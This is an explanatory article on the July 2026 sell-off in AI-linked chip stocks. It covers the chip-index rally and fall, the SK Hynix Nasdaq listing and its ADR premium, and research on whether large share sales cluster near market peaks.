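# The July 2026 sell-off in AI stocks and the argument over an AI bubble

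## What are AI stocks, and why had they risen so far by June 2026?

In July 2026, shares in companies that supply chips to AI data centres fell steeply, first in the United States and then, more sharply, in South Korea. The fall followed the fastest rally in chip shares on record and started an argument over whether an AI bubble had burst.

"AI stocks" is a loose label for shares whose price depends heavily on expected AI spending or AI profits. There is no official list. Some of these companies spend the money (the large cloud companies and the developers of AI models), and others receive it (chipmakers, memory makers and other data-centre suppliers). The two groups had very different years on the stock market.

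### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are the main "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Their spending on new data centres counts as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that should last for years. Analysts estimated Microsoft's capex for 2026 at $148 billion, according to the Chinese-language newsletter samuel6788. In late July, Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the following year, much of it on data-centre chips, according to *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026).

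A good part of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. AI processors need data quickly, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside them. That memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. In June, samuel6788 reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said all three qualified to supply the HBM4 generation. Data centres also buy plenty of more ordinary memory and storage from companies such as Sandisk.

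TSMC and the memory makers then spend part of their revenue on machinery. The Dutch company ASML sells them lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research sell other factory equipment.

Every payment along this chain is a cost to one company and revenue to the next. The hyperscalers spend now and have to earn the money back later from customers who pay for AI services. Nvidia and Micron book their revenue when they deliver, whether or not those customers ever materialize. But their future orders depend on the hyperscalers continuing to spend, and so, indirectly, do ASML's. Doubts about the budgets of a few US companies can therefore move share prices in Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands on the same day.

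### What a share price rests on

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. The usual measure of what investors pay for that claim is the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. The "forward" version uses the profit analysts expect over the next twelve months.

A company's share price can fall despite good results if investors had already paid for even better ones. Suppose a chipmaker earns $5 a share this year and investors expect $10 next year. If they will pay 20 times expected profit, a share costs $200. Then they cut their forecast to $8 and, because they are less sure about later years, will pay only 15 times expected profit. The share price falls 40% to $120, even though profit is still expected to rise 60%.

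A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia closed at $199 on 24 June (The Financial News, 2026), and with about 24 billion shares, it was worth about $4.8 trillion.

An index combines the prices of many shares into one number. Three of them matter most here:

- The S&P 500 covers 500 or so large US companies and weights them by market value, so Nvidia counts for more than any other.
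- The PHLX Semiconductor Index (the "chip index" from here on, SOX to traders) tracks 30 large chip companies with US-traded shares. It has a "modified" weighting by market value, in the wording of Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*. The modification keeps the giants from swamping the rest.
- The KOSPI is South Korea's main index. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up more than half of it by July 2026, which made it to a large extent a bet on memory chips.

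A drawdown is the percentage fall from a previous peak. By convention, a drawdown of at least 10% is a correction and one of at least 20% is a bear market. Some investors watch these thresholds, though nothing economic happens at them. In July, with the chip index 19% below its peak, the strategist Michael Field warned in Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* that reaching 20% "could cause further selling".

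"Bubble" is a much stronger word. It means that prices are well above what expected profits can justify, and that buyers pay them because they expect to sell to someone else for more. A price chart can't show either condition, because a share can lose half its value or triple without a bubble if the outlook for its profits has changed enough. Whether the 2026 rally was a bubble therefore depends partly on how much of it came from profits.

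### The rally

The chip index closed at 7,294.84 on 5 December 2025, according to *PHLX Semiconductor (NASDAQSOX)* (2025), a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. On 18 June 2026 it closed at 14,341.78, up 6.4% on the day, with all 30 of its companies rising, the market-news service AskFuzz reported. The index had nearly doubled in little more than six months and nearly tripled from its low of the preceding year, which was 5,101.03 according to Google Finance's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector*.

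It rose further to a record on Monday 22 June, according to Vlastelica. The level that day was roughly 14,600, give or take a couple of hundred points. This estimate starts from Nasdaq's closing figure of 13,203.57 for 26 June, adds the gains of the next two sessions, subtracts July's 21% loss, and takes the result to be 23% below the peak. The KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index, also closed at a record on 22 June, at 9,114.55, according to SBS Star's *Kospi Hits Another Record High to Close at 9,114 Amid Iran Negotiations* (2026). That was 37% above its close eight weeks earlier, on 28 April, when it set a then-record of 6,641.02, as reported in The Financial News' *KOSPI Sets New Record Run... Closes at Another All-Time High* (2026).

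The wider American market also rose in the first half of 2026, but by much less. The S&P 500 ended June at 7,499.36, up 9.6% since January, and its second quarter was its best since 2020, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The chip index gained 87.8% in the second quarter. That was its largest quarterly gain in records going back to 1994, which include the dot-com years, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026).

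Memory chips did the most to set this quarter apart. According to Axios, data centres needed far more memory than before, but supply could hardly grow because new chip factories take a great deal of time and money to build, so prices shot up. When the price of a chip rises and the cost of making it does not, nearly all of the increase is profit. Micron earned $1.91 a share in the quarter that ended in May 2025 and $25.11 a share a year later, about a thirteenfold increase, while its revenue grew roughly fourfold.

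South Korea's trade figures also show that customers were already paying for chips, whatever investors expected of the future. Chip exports in May were 169% higher than a year before (Ordonez, 2026, *South Korean Shares Set Fresh Record on Tech Rally*), and in the first 20 days of June they nearly tripled (Ordonez, 2026, *South Korean Shares Set New Record*).

Micron's share price rose 836.5% in the twelve months to the end of June, adding more than $1.1 trillion to its market value. Its profits grew even faster. Quarterly profit had multiplied by about 13 and the share price by a little over 9, so investors were paying less for each dollar of Micron's latest profit than they had a year earlier. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *半导体史上最强季度背后* (2026), put Micron's forward price-to-earnings ratio at about 8, against 20 for the S&P 500.

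However, a ratio of 8 may not be a bargain. Memory makers have a long history of booms and busts, and some on Wall Street took the low ratio as a warning that Micron's profits were near their peak. If next year's profit is the best for a decade, 8 times that profit may be a fairly high price.

The chip index as a whole traded at 26 times expected profit, according to 凤凰网, compared with a ten-year average of 19. Analysts had raised their forecast for chip companies' profit growth in 2027 from 35% in April to 49%. The rally therefore came both from investors expecting much larger profits and from their paying more than usual for each dollar of those profits. At its average ratio, with the same profit forecasts, the index would have stood about 27% lower. The ratio had been higher still in 2024, when it reached 30. Sean Sun, a portfolio manager at Thornburg Investment Management with holdings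 in several chip companies, judged the valuations stretched but not excessive, though he acknowledged that some shares were priced for perfection. Intel, at about 100 times expected profit, and the chip designer Arm, at more than 140, are plausible examples.

### Who gained and who did not

Nvidia had little part in the 2026 rise. It was the largest company in the world by market value, worth about $5 trillion, but it had gained most of that value in earlier years. By 29 June its shares were up 4.5% for 2026, the weakest gain of any company in the chip index, while Micron was up 301% and Sandisk 764%. Nvidia's forward price-to-earnings ratio was 18, its lowest since 2018 and half its ten-year average. Sun explained the gap by saying that investors were buying the companies that made whatever was in short supply. Memory was scarce, so its makers could charge high prices, which Nvidia had to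 pay.

The gap persisted through the first weeks of the sell-off. On 17 July, ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) put the gains for the year at 209% for Micron, 506% for Sandisk and 10% for Nvidia. Gains measured from January can hide recent losses, though. Micron had been up 301% at the end of June, so its shares had lost 23% of their value in under three weeks, a large enough fall to count as a bear market. Someone who bought in January had still tripled their money.

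The hyperscalers did worse than Nvidia. Vanguard, the fund manager, calculated that AI companies other than the hyperscalers returned 100% in the first half of 2026, while the S&P 500 returned 9%. The Magnificent Seven, the seven largest US technology companies, which include Nvidia and all four hyperscalers, lost 1%. Most of the seven had peaked around the start of June, as Rapley (2026) pointed out in *Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?*, some weeks before the chip index did.

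So investors had bid up the companies that receive AI spending and slightly marked down the group that contains the biggest spenders. These two judgments are difficult to reconcile. The hyperscalers' own shares look too cheap if their investments are going to pay off handsomely, and if not, it is hard to see why they would keep placing orders on the scale needed to justify Micron's share price. Investors could hold both views if they thought the hyperscalers would keep spending, whatever the return, for fear of falling behind one another, but that is a weak basis for a rally.

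### The falls before July

Prices fell sharply at one point on their way to the June peak. On 12 May the chip index dropped as much as 6.8%, its biggest intraday fall in over a year, before recovering part of the loss. It was still up more than 60% for the year, according to The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026).

The chip index fell 12% from 3 to 10 June (Randewich, 2026, *Live Markets*), which is a correction by the usual convention. Most of the fall came on Friday 5 June. A companion Nasdaq index that moves by twice the chip index's daily change fell 20.5% that day, from 7,565.70 to 6,012.82 (FRED, *PHLX Semiconductor 2.0x Daily Leveraged (NASDAQSOX2DL)*, 2026), so the chip index must have lost about 10.3%.

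The index lost 7.9% in the week of 22 to 26 June, which 凤凰网 called the largest weekly fall since April 2025. No week in early June can therefore have been the worst since 2020, although *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) ranked one that way. The comparison with 2020 does seem to fit the one-day fall on 5 June.

The chip index recovered almost as abruptly. On Monday 8 June it was up 7% at one point, with Micron and Intel both gaining more than 10%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至7% 美光、英特尔均涨超10%* (2026). samuel6788 wrote at the time that market participants generally regarded the drop as a healthy correction within a rising market. That view held up for a while. On 15 June the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement to end their war, oil prices fell, and the index jumped about 5.5% to a record close.

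On 23 June, the day after the peak, the chip index fell 7.9% and Micron fell 13%, according to Reuters' *Chip stocks plunge but bargain hunters limit scale of tech rout* (2026). Nvidia fell 4.1%, which took its market value back below $5 trillion. Micron then reported exceptionally strong quarterly results, and its shares rose more than 15%. On 26 June the index fell another 5.3% and Sandisk fell more than 10%, according to 金融界's *美股半导体板块遭重创！费城指数暴跌5.29%，安森美狂泻23.66%，AI大顶？* (2026). The index rose 3.8% and 3.9% on the last two trading days of the month and ended June about 3% below its record. Up to 29 June, it had closed within 1% of the previous day's level only once that month.

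## How far did US chip shares fall in July 2026?

The chip index fell 21% in July, leaving it about 23% below its record of 22 June. Its lowest close, probably on 29 July, was about 30% below the record. Over most of the month, the S&P 500 fell about 1%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large, mostly long-established American companies, rose slightly.

Chip shares had risen steeply before July. On 30 June, 28 of the 30 companies in the chip index gained, and the index finished the half-year up 101%, according to 金融界's *道指再创新高，芯片股卷土重来，闪迪半年飙涨857%、费城半导体指数翻倍* (2026). Sandisk rose 10.9% that day, for a half-year gain of 858%, and the research firm Bernstein raised its price target for the stock from $1,700 to $3,000. Four weeks later Sandisk's shares had lost more than half their value.

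### The first two weeks

The chip index fell 6.3% on Wednesday 1 July and 5.4% on Thursday 2 July, as Constantin reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (2026). The 12% in the title is the sum of the two falls, rounded up. Thursday's fall started from a lower level, so the loss over the two days was 11.4%. Micron dropped more than 10% on Wednesday alone. Sandisk, Applied Materials and Lam Research lost about 10% each, and Intel and the chip designer Marvell about 9%.

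The index had gained 7.9% on the Monday and Tuesday just before these two days, so it fell only 4.4% over the week, which a holiday had shortened to four sessions.

The Dow closed at a record of about 52,900 that Thursday. Apple accounted for much of the rise, gaining 5% after Bloomberg reported that the company had told suppliers to prepare for 10 million foldable iPhones. All three main American indices (the Dow, the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite) finished the week higher.

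The chip index regained between 2% and 3% in the second week of July. At the close on 2 July it had been up about 78% for the year. By Friday 10 July it was up 83%, but still more than 11% below its June record, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026). SK Hynix rose more than 10% in its American debut that Friday.

At this point, analysts' price targets still implied gains of more than 60% for Micron, more than 40% for Nvidia and more than 30% for Sandisk. US brokers had been raising their targets, but part of the implied gains came from the fall in share prices, since a lower price widens the gap even when the target stays the same.

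### Into a bear market

The slide resumed in the third week. On Thursday 16 July, TSMC announced a 77% rise in quarterly profit, but its US-listed shares fell 2.3%. The chip companies in the S&P 500 fell 4.3% as a group, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026). Sandisk, Intel and the storage makers Western Digital and Seagate fell by between 5.8% and 12.6%.

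The same article put the sector's gain for the year at nearly 70%. If that figure refers to the chip index, the index had lost about 7% in four sessions and stood roughly 18% below its record. Morningstar's figure of 19%, given with Field's warning about what might happen at 20%, is consistent with the index's level on those days.

The index fell into a bear market on Friday 17 July, according to a headline the next morning linked from 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌超4%* (2026). By the earlier estimate of the June record, that means it closed below about 11,700.

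In afternoon trading that Friday, the memory makers Micron and Sandisk were up 3.5% and nearly 2%, while Applied Materials was down 4.6%, TSMC more than 3% and Nvidia 1.4%, according to ABC News. So the selling had spread to companies that had held up better until then, and CNA's *Wall St ends lower for the day and week* (2026) described it as broadening. "It's like the market has chip fatigue," said Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at the investment firm Carson Group.

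### The last week of July

The index fell again for three sessions in a row from Friday 24 July, losing 4.49% on the third, Tuesday 28 July, as reported in 证券时报's *盘中急拉，道指涨超500点！费城半导体指数三连跌*. On Thursday 23 July, it had opened lower and then turned upwards, according to a headline linked from 每日经济新闻's *美股AI硬件个股快速走弱 费城半导体指数回吐5%涨幅而转跌* (2026).

Sandisk fell the most, losing 11% on the Monday and 14.2% on the Tuesday, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (2026). Those two falls compound to nearly 24% and brought its loss for the month to more than 50%. On the Tuesday, Micron fell 8.9%, AMD and Arm fell more than 8%, and Applied Materials and Marvell fell more than 7%. The World Socialist Web Site argues against the AI boom on political grounds, but its prices for that day match those in 证券时报.

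The falls at the start of that week were much steeper in Seoul. In New York, the chip index fell again on the morning of Wednesday 29 July. About 75 minutes after the opening it was down more than 4%, with Micron down 5% and Nvidia nearly 3%, according to 第一财经.

The table below compares chip shares with the broad indices. The mid-July figures for Nvidia, Micron and Sandisk are from ABC News, as of the afternoon of 17 July; the other mid-July figures are for 16 July. The changes for the chip index and the three companies are calculated from rounded gains since January, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

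| | On 30 June | Change by mid-July | Change by late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 52,319.20 | +0.4% | +0.8% (28 July) |
| S&P 500 | 7,499.36 | +0.5% | −0.9% (28 July) |
| Nasdaq Composite | 26,213.72 | −1.3% | −5.1% (28 July) |
| Chip index | about 14,240 | about −16% | −21% (whole month) |
| Nvidia | up about 7% for the year | about +3% | – |
| Micron | up 301% for the year (29 June) | −23% | – |
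| Sandisk | up 858% for the year | −37% | more than −50% (28 July) |

Nvidia, the largest chip company in the world, was worth slightly more in mid-July than at the end of June, even though the chip index had entered a bear market. It had barely taken part in the rally, so it had fewer gains to lose. The biggest falls were in the shares that had risen most, especially Sandisk's.

### How narrow the fall was

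Chip companies made up more than 20% of the S&P 500 in July, up from 8% three or four years earlier, according to Paul Nolte, a market strategist at the wealth manager Murphy & Sylvest. "If you look at the rest of the market, it's doing fine," The Straits Times quoted him as saying.

The figures for 16 July support his claim. A 4.3% fall in a fifth of the index lowers the whole index by about 0.86%. The S&P 500 lost only 0.51% that day, so the other four-fifths must have risen by about 0.4% on average. Healthcare shares gained 2.2%. Forty-two companies in the S&P 500 reached their highest price in a year and two reached their lowest, even though the index fell.

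The gap between chip shares and the wider market was even wider on Tuesday 28 July. The chip index fell 4.49%, while the S&P 500 rose 0.21% and the Dow rose 1.03% to 52,747.32. Boeing gained more than 4%, and the big airlines 2% or more. Alphabet rose more than 2%, Microsoft rose more than 1%, and Nvidia edged up despite the fall in the chip index.

Commentators call this rotation: investors sell one kind of share and put the proceeds into another. Every sale needs a buyer, so no money leaves the shares being sold, but the selling lowers their price and the sellers' purchases raise the prices of other shares. Constantin described the first days of July as a move from companies that build AI infrastructure to those that sell AI, chiefly makers of business software. On that reading, investors still believed in AI but had changed their minds about who would profit from it.

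Share prices are better evidence that investors moved out of chips than that they moved into software. On 16 July the technology sector as a whole fell 1.8%, and healthcare was the clear winner. On 30 July Microsoft made an enormous gain and chip shares rose steeply with it, which would not happen if investors were simply selling one to buy the other. Microsoft and Alphabet held up well while chips were falling, but so did Boeing and the airlines.

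Fund flows are also mixed evidence for a rotation. Investors withdrew about $11 billion from US chip funds in the week that ended on 24 June, the largest weekly withdrawal this century, according to LSEG Lipper data reported by BNN Bloomberg. But they had put in about $12 billion over the previous two weeks, so slightly more money entered the funds than left them over the three weeks. The withdrawal also came before July's losses began.

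### Why the published figures differ

On 17 July, the day the chip index entered a bear market, ABC News reported that SMH, a fund that holds 25 large chip companies, was down 9.5% over one month. The index's 20% fall and the fund's 9.5% fall can both be right because they are measured from different dates. The index's fall is measured from its record on 22 June. The fund's is measured from about 17 June, just before the index rose 6.4% in one day on 18 June.

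The choice of starting date accounts for around two-thirds of the difference between 20% and 9.5%. The chip index closed at about 13,480 on 17 June, and a fall from there to the bear-market line of about 11,700 is 13%. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because SMH gives Nvidia, which had hardly fallen, a much larger weight than the chip index does. ABC News also took its figure before the close.

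A one-day difference in the end date can matter just as much. 金融界 gives the chip index's record second-quarter gain as 87.75%, while *费城半导体指数飙升81%，“三巨头”市值暴增2万亿领涨美股芯片股* (后, 2026), published the same day, gives 81%. The index rose 3.92% on 30 June. Without that session, the 87.75% gain falls to 80.7%, so the lower figure almost certainly stops at 29 June.

Constantin puts the chip index's gain in the first half of the year at "more than 80%", which is technically true, but the index doubled. The figure may instead be for SMH, which rose 82% over the same period.

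Some reported figures differ only because they were taken at different times. On 28 July ASML lost 2.9% in Europe and more than 4% in New York, where trading continues for several hours after Amsterdam closes. The Nasdaq Composite fell by as much as 1.8% that day, and the World Socialist Web Site put its loss since the start of June at almost 10%. The index recovered nearly all of the day's fall before the close, which would make the loss since the start of June about 8%. Asian outlets also tend to date a New York session to the following day, so readers can easily count one fall twice.

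### The "$1 trillion" loss

On 29 July, Baystreet.ca, a Canadian site for retail investors, published *Chip Stocks Lose $1 Trillion Of Value As A.I. Trade Reverses*. The article discusses the shares of Sandisk, Micron and Intel "over the past month", so the $1 trillion loss probably covers the end of June to 28 July. Baystreet.ca presumably took the total from another source.

The market values of a few companies allow a rough check. According to 后, Micron's shares rose by more than 240% in the second quarter, adding about $920 billion to its market value. That implies a value of around $1.3 trillion at the end of June. Similar calculations give about $950 billion for AMD and $700 billion for Intel. By 17 July, Micron had lost 23%, or about $300 billion, and AMD had lost $150 billion, leaving it worth about $800 billion.

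Two companies had together lost about $450 billion before the worst days of the month, and Sandisk, Intel and the equipment makers also had large losses. A total loss of $1 trillion is therefore plausible, though it looks low for the whole sector over the whole month. The figure may cover a shorter period or fewer companies. It is comparable with figures for other sell-offs only if they cover the same companies over the same length of time.

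When a share price drops, every share in the company loses value on paper, including the great majority that nobody traded that day, but only shareholders who sell turn the change into cash. The same is true of gains, such as the $450 billion rise in Microsoft's market value on 30 July.

### The rebound, and what it takes to undo a fall

The chip index rebounded 8% on Thursday 30 July, according to another headline linked from 每日经济新闻. On Friday it rose 5% at the opening but lost the whole gain within about 40 minutes. In that time Micron went from 6% up to 4.2% down, and Sandisk from nearly 10% up to more than 6% down. Prices then climbed again. SOXX, a fund that holds much the same shares as the index, gained 16.8% over the four sessions from Thursday to Tuesday 4 August.

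These figures give a rough idea of how low the index had been. If it finished July down 21%, after jumping 8% on the 30th and staying about flat on the 31st, it must have closed on 29 July about 27% below its end-of-June level and 29% below its record. The gap from the record would be 27% if the index fell 3% on the 31st, or 31% if it rose 3%.

After a fall, a share has to rise by a larger percentage to recover, because the rise starts from a lower price. If a share falls 21% from $100, it costs $79. To get back to $100, it has to gain $21 on $79, which is 26.6%. In general, undoing a fall of *f* takes a rise of *f*/(1 − *f*). Undoing a 23% fall takes a 30% rise, and Sandisk, which lost half its value, would have to double.

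By the same calculation, SOXX's 16.8% gain was enough to reverse a 14.4% fall. If the chip index rose by the same percentage from its estimated low, it was about 17% below its June record on 4 August and needed to rise about 21% to reach it again.

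## Why was SK Hynix's US share sale taken for the top of the market?

SK Hynix began trading on Nasdaq on Friday 10 July, between two slides in US chip shares. It had raised $26.5 billion, the most any foreign company had raised in a first US share sale. The following Monday, its shares in Seoul fell 15.4%. A huge share sale at a high price, followed by a sudden fall, is roughly what people expect to see at the top of a market. SK Hynix also planned to spend the money on memory factories, and memory booms have tended to end with too many of them.

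The sale came too late to mark the exact top. According to SK Hynix's *Prospectus* (2026), the company's Seoul shares reached a record close of 2,919,000 won in June and had fallen by a quarter, to 2,186,000 won, by 9 July, the day it priced the offering. The looser claim, that a sale this large suggests the market is near its peak, is harder to dismiss.

### What SK Hynix sold, and why

SK Hynix makes two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and flash memory keeps data when the power is off. HBM is made of DRAM chips stacked in layers. SK Hynix had 56% of the world HBM market in early 2026.

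SK Hynix sold 177.9 million American depositary receipts (ADRs) at $149 each. ADRs trade in the United States and represent shares of a foreign company. Ten of these ADRs represent one SK Hynix share, so the company created 17.79 million new shares, about 2.5% of its existing total. It capped the sale at that size partly to keep its largest shareholder, SK Square, above the 20% stake that Korean law requires.

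The stated purpose of the sale was to pay for factories. Jing Jie Yu, an equity analyst at Morningstar, argued in the firm's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's record US IPO tests the AI trade's hottest corner* that the company mainly wanted to close the valuation gap between Korean and American memory makers. SK Hynix traded at about 5.8 times expected profit and Micron at about 7, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix shares jump in marquee US debut as AI euphoria persists* (2026). Matching Micron's ratio would have raised SK Hynix's share price by about a fifth. The listing could also bring in index funds. Fortune (2026) gave the example of the Invesco QQQ Trust, a $482 billion fund that would have to buy the ADRs if they joined the Nasdaq 100 index.

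Demand was strong. A source told Reuters that investors had asked for more than seven times the number of ADRs on offer, though investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. The investment firms Baillie Gifford, Coatue and Situational Awareness Partners had indicated that they might buy up to $7 billion between them. SK Hynix set the price 2.7% above its average share price in Seoul over the previous three days, whereas listed companies usually have to offer new shares at a discount. On their first day of trading, the ADRs opened at $170 and closed at $168.01, 12.8% above the offer price, according to AP's *SK hynix rises nearly 13% in debut on Wall Street* (2026).

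### The fall on 13 July

The Seoul market had closed for the weekend before New York opened, so Monday was Korean investors' first chance to respond. The shares fell 15.37%, according to Sharecast News' *SK Hynix logs biggest single-day decline on record* (2026), and closed at 1,845,000 won, 37% below their June record. Yang, Hunter and Chauhan, in *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut as memory chip euphoria cools*, called it only the biggest fall in nearly two decades. Even if it was a record, that means less than it seems to, because the Korean exchange limited daily moves to 15% until June 2015. A fall this large was therefore impossible for more than half of SK Hynix's time as a listed company.

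The company lost about $160 billion of market value that Monday, six times what it had just raised. Dilution cannot account for this loss, because although the existing shareholders' stake shrank to 97.6%, the company gained $26 billion in cash by selling the new shares for slightly more than the market price.

*SK hynix Plummets* (Park, 2026) summarizes several other reasons given by Kim Seok-hwan, an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities. Some investors who had bought in anticipation of the listing took their profits once it happened. One Korean institution had reportedly forecast second-quarter operating profit about 8% below what the market expected. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares were also selling, and some of these sales were forced. Forced sales had jumped from 29 billion won on 8 July to 142 billion won on 9 July, the day before the listing.

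Ryu Young-ho of NH Investment & Securities told Reuters that shipments of HBM4 had not picked up as investors had hoped. He also saw a drawback in SK Hynix's lead in HBM, because prices of ordinary DRAM had been rising and Samsung, which sells relatively more of it, stood to gain more. Lee (2026), in *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows*, added the broader worry that the AI boom might be nearing its peak.

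### How an ADR is tied to the home share

Each SK Hynix ADR represents a tenth of a share. Citibank, the depositary, issues the ADRs against shares it holds through a custodian in Korea. A holder can return ten ADRs, pay a fee and receive one share that trades in Seoul. In principle, a shareholder can also deposit a share and receive ten ADRs.

These exchanges normally keep the two prices close together. If ten ADRs cost less than a share, traders buy ADRs, exchange them for shares and sell those in Seoul. If ten ADRs cost more, they do the reverse and sell ADRs in New York. Sosnick (2026), who began his career making such trades, recalled that the gaps were small and brief even when traders dealt by telephone.

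The usual measure of the gap is the ADR premium:

premium = (ADR price × ADRs per share × won per dollar ÷ Seoul price) − 1

On 10 July the ADR closed at $168.01 and the share at about 2,180,000 won, and the exchange rate was about 1,500 won to the dollar. Ten ADRs were therefore worth 168.01 × 10 × 1,500 = 2,520,150 won, or 1.156 times the share price. That is a premium of 15.6%, the same as Mirae Asset's figure.

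The ADR's premium over the Seoul shares depends on when each price was taken, because the two markets are never open together. On 13 July, 财新网's *SK海力士韩股现历史最大单日跌幅 美股IPO高开后亦下跌* (2026) put the premium at 36%, while Yang and colleagues gave 25.6%. The higher figure compares Monday's close in Seoul with the previous Friday's close in New York. By the time New York opened on Monday, the ADR was falling too.

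| | ADR price | Seoul price (won) | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (offer price) | $149.00 | 2,186,000 | about 3% |
| 10 July | $168.01 | about 2,180,000 | 15.6% |
| 13 July (early New York trading) | $154.70 | 1,845,000 | 25.6% |
| 14 July | $193.92 | about 1,913,000 | 51% |
| 22 July | – | – | about 33% |
| 29 July | below $149 | – | about 20% |
| mid-October | – | – | about 45% |

A 51% premium for SK Hynix's ADRs over its Seoul shares would normally vanish within hours. It lasted because shareholders could not create more ADRs. ADRs were limited to 2.5% of the company's shares, and the July sale had used up the whole allowance (赵, *转换额度耗尽！SK海力士ADR套利窗口关闭，此前价差一度高达51%*). Shareholders could obtain ADRs only after somebody else had converted ADRs back into shares, and there was little reason to do that while the ADRs were worth more. Conversion was impossible in either direction until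 29 July, when the new shares were due to list in Seoul (赵, *美股溢价飞天！海力士的"美股-韩股"套利交易最早要到7月29日，且散户无法参与*). Conversions into ADRs also needed approval from regulators, who had to consider the exchange rate (Money Today, 2026).

So once conversion opened, the premium could rise without limit but could not fall far below zero. Traders could still bet on the premium shrinking by selling borrowed ADRs and buying shares in Seoul, but this was risky. On Tuesday 14 July the ADR rose 27.29%, according to Edaily, while the Seoul share rose less than 4%. A trader who had placed $100 on each side of that bet on Monday lost about $23 in a day. Options on the ADR had just begun trading, and many buyers wanted short-dated contracts that pay out if the price rises.

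TSMC's American securities have similar restrictions and also trade at a premium, which averaged 12.6% over the past five years, according to Bloomberg data that 赵 quoted. A study of the years 2000 to 2023 found an average of only about 2% to 3%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yao-Tung Chen, Professor at Ming Chuan University, Shares Insights in Written Interview*. Both figures can be right if the premium has averaged more than 20% since 2024. SK Hynix's premium was back at about 45% in October, when 노 (2026), in *美 50% 비싼 SK하이닉스···ADR 프리미엄 언제까지*, discussed buybacks and a further issue of ADRs as possible ways to reduce it.

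### Did investors sell in Seoul to buy in New York?

Before July, a foreign fund that wanted SK Hynix generally had to buy it in Seoul. The ADR let American funds buy it in dollars during their own trading day, and index funds might buy the ADR later. A fund that preferred the ADR would sell its Korean shares to pay for it. Other investors could buy the ADR and sell the Korean shares as a bet that the ADR's premium would rise. UBS recommended this trade on 7 July, according to a headline linked from 赵's article.

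*SK hynix shares plunge after blockbuster Nasdaq ADR debut* (Chen, 2026) listed such a shift among the possible causes of Monday's fall. The trading figures are consistent with this, since foreign investors sold 1.41 trillion won of shares that day. But Korean institutions sold slightly more, and the ADR fell about 9% in New York. If investors had mainly been swapping Seoul shares for ADRs, the ADR should have risen. Switching may help explain why the fall was steeper in Seoul, but demand for SK Hynix fell in both markets that day.

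Lee (2026), in *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home*, reported that some Korean investors were switching to the ADRs at steep premiums over the Seoul share price, though analysts saw little economic rationale for doing so. When the premium shrank from 51% to 20%, ADR holders lost about a fifth of their money on top of whatever the Seoul share lost.

The ADR's 51% premium over the Seoul share is some of the clearest evidence of overpricing in the episode. Whether Micron was worth its June price depends on profits nobody can know yet. The ADR and the Seoul share are claims on the same profits, so no forecast about AI can explain the gap between their prices. Convenience and easier trading justify some premium, but surely not one that large. However, the overpricing was in a small, capped supply of ADRs, and it does not follow that the Seoul shares were overpriced too.

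### Why large share sales might cluster near peaks

Share sales are taken as a sign of a market top for two reasons. Managers know more about their company than outsiders do, and they prefer to sell shares when the price is high. New shares also absorb money that might otherwise have gone into existing ones. Well-known examples include the private equity firm Blackstone, which went public in June 2007, just before the credit crisis, and the commodity trader Glencore, which did so in May 2011, close to the top of a commodity boom.

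Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, applied the first part to SK Hynix on the day it listed. He called chips the most crowded trade in the world and said of the company and its bankers, "They're seeing excessive valuations, and they want to take advantage of it." Hayes did not say when the peak would be. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of the investment analysis platform Reflexivity, thought investors might be more selective about share sales that came after SK Hynix's, which is a mild version of the second part.

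The second part is plausible because the amounts were large. US IPOs raised $104.8 billion in the second quarter, most of it for SpaceX, and SK Hynix then sought another $26.5 billion. That is more than twice what investors had put into US chip funds during their two strong weeks in June, but it is small compared with SK Hynix's market value of about $1 trillion.

Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler tested the idea on the whole American market in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). For the years 1928 to 1997, they calculated the equity share, which is the proportion of the money companies raised by selling shares and debt that came from shares. When it was high, the stock market tended to do badly the following year, and at times the predicted return was negative. Investors who foresaw a negative return would not hold shares, so Baker and Wurgler concluded that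 the market had been overpriced and that companies had taken advantage.

Butler, Grullon and Weston countered in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005) that the pattern can arise without foresight. If companies sell more shares as prices rise, sales keep growing until prices happen to fall, and in hindsight the largest sales came just before the fall. An investor during the boom could not have used this to predict the fall, because each new record in share sales looks like the one before it until prices drop. Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler replied in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables* (2006) that the effect is real but, in their simulations, much too small to explain the original result.

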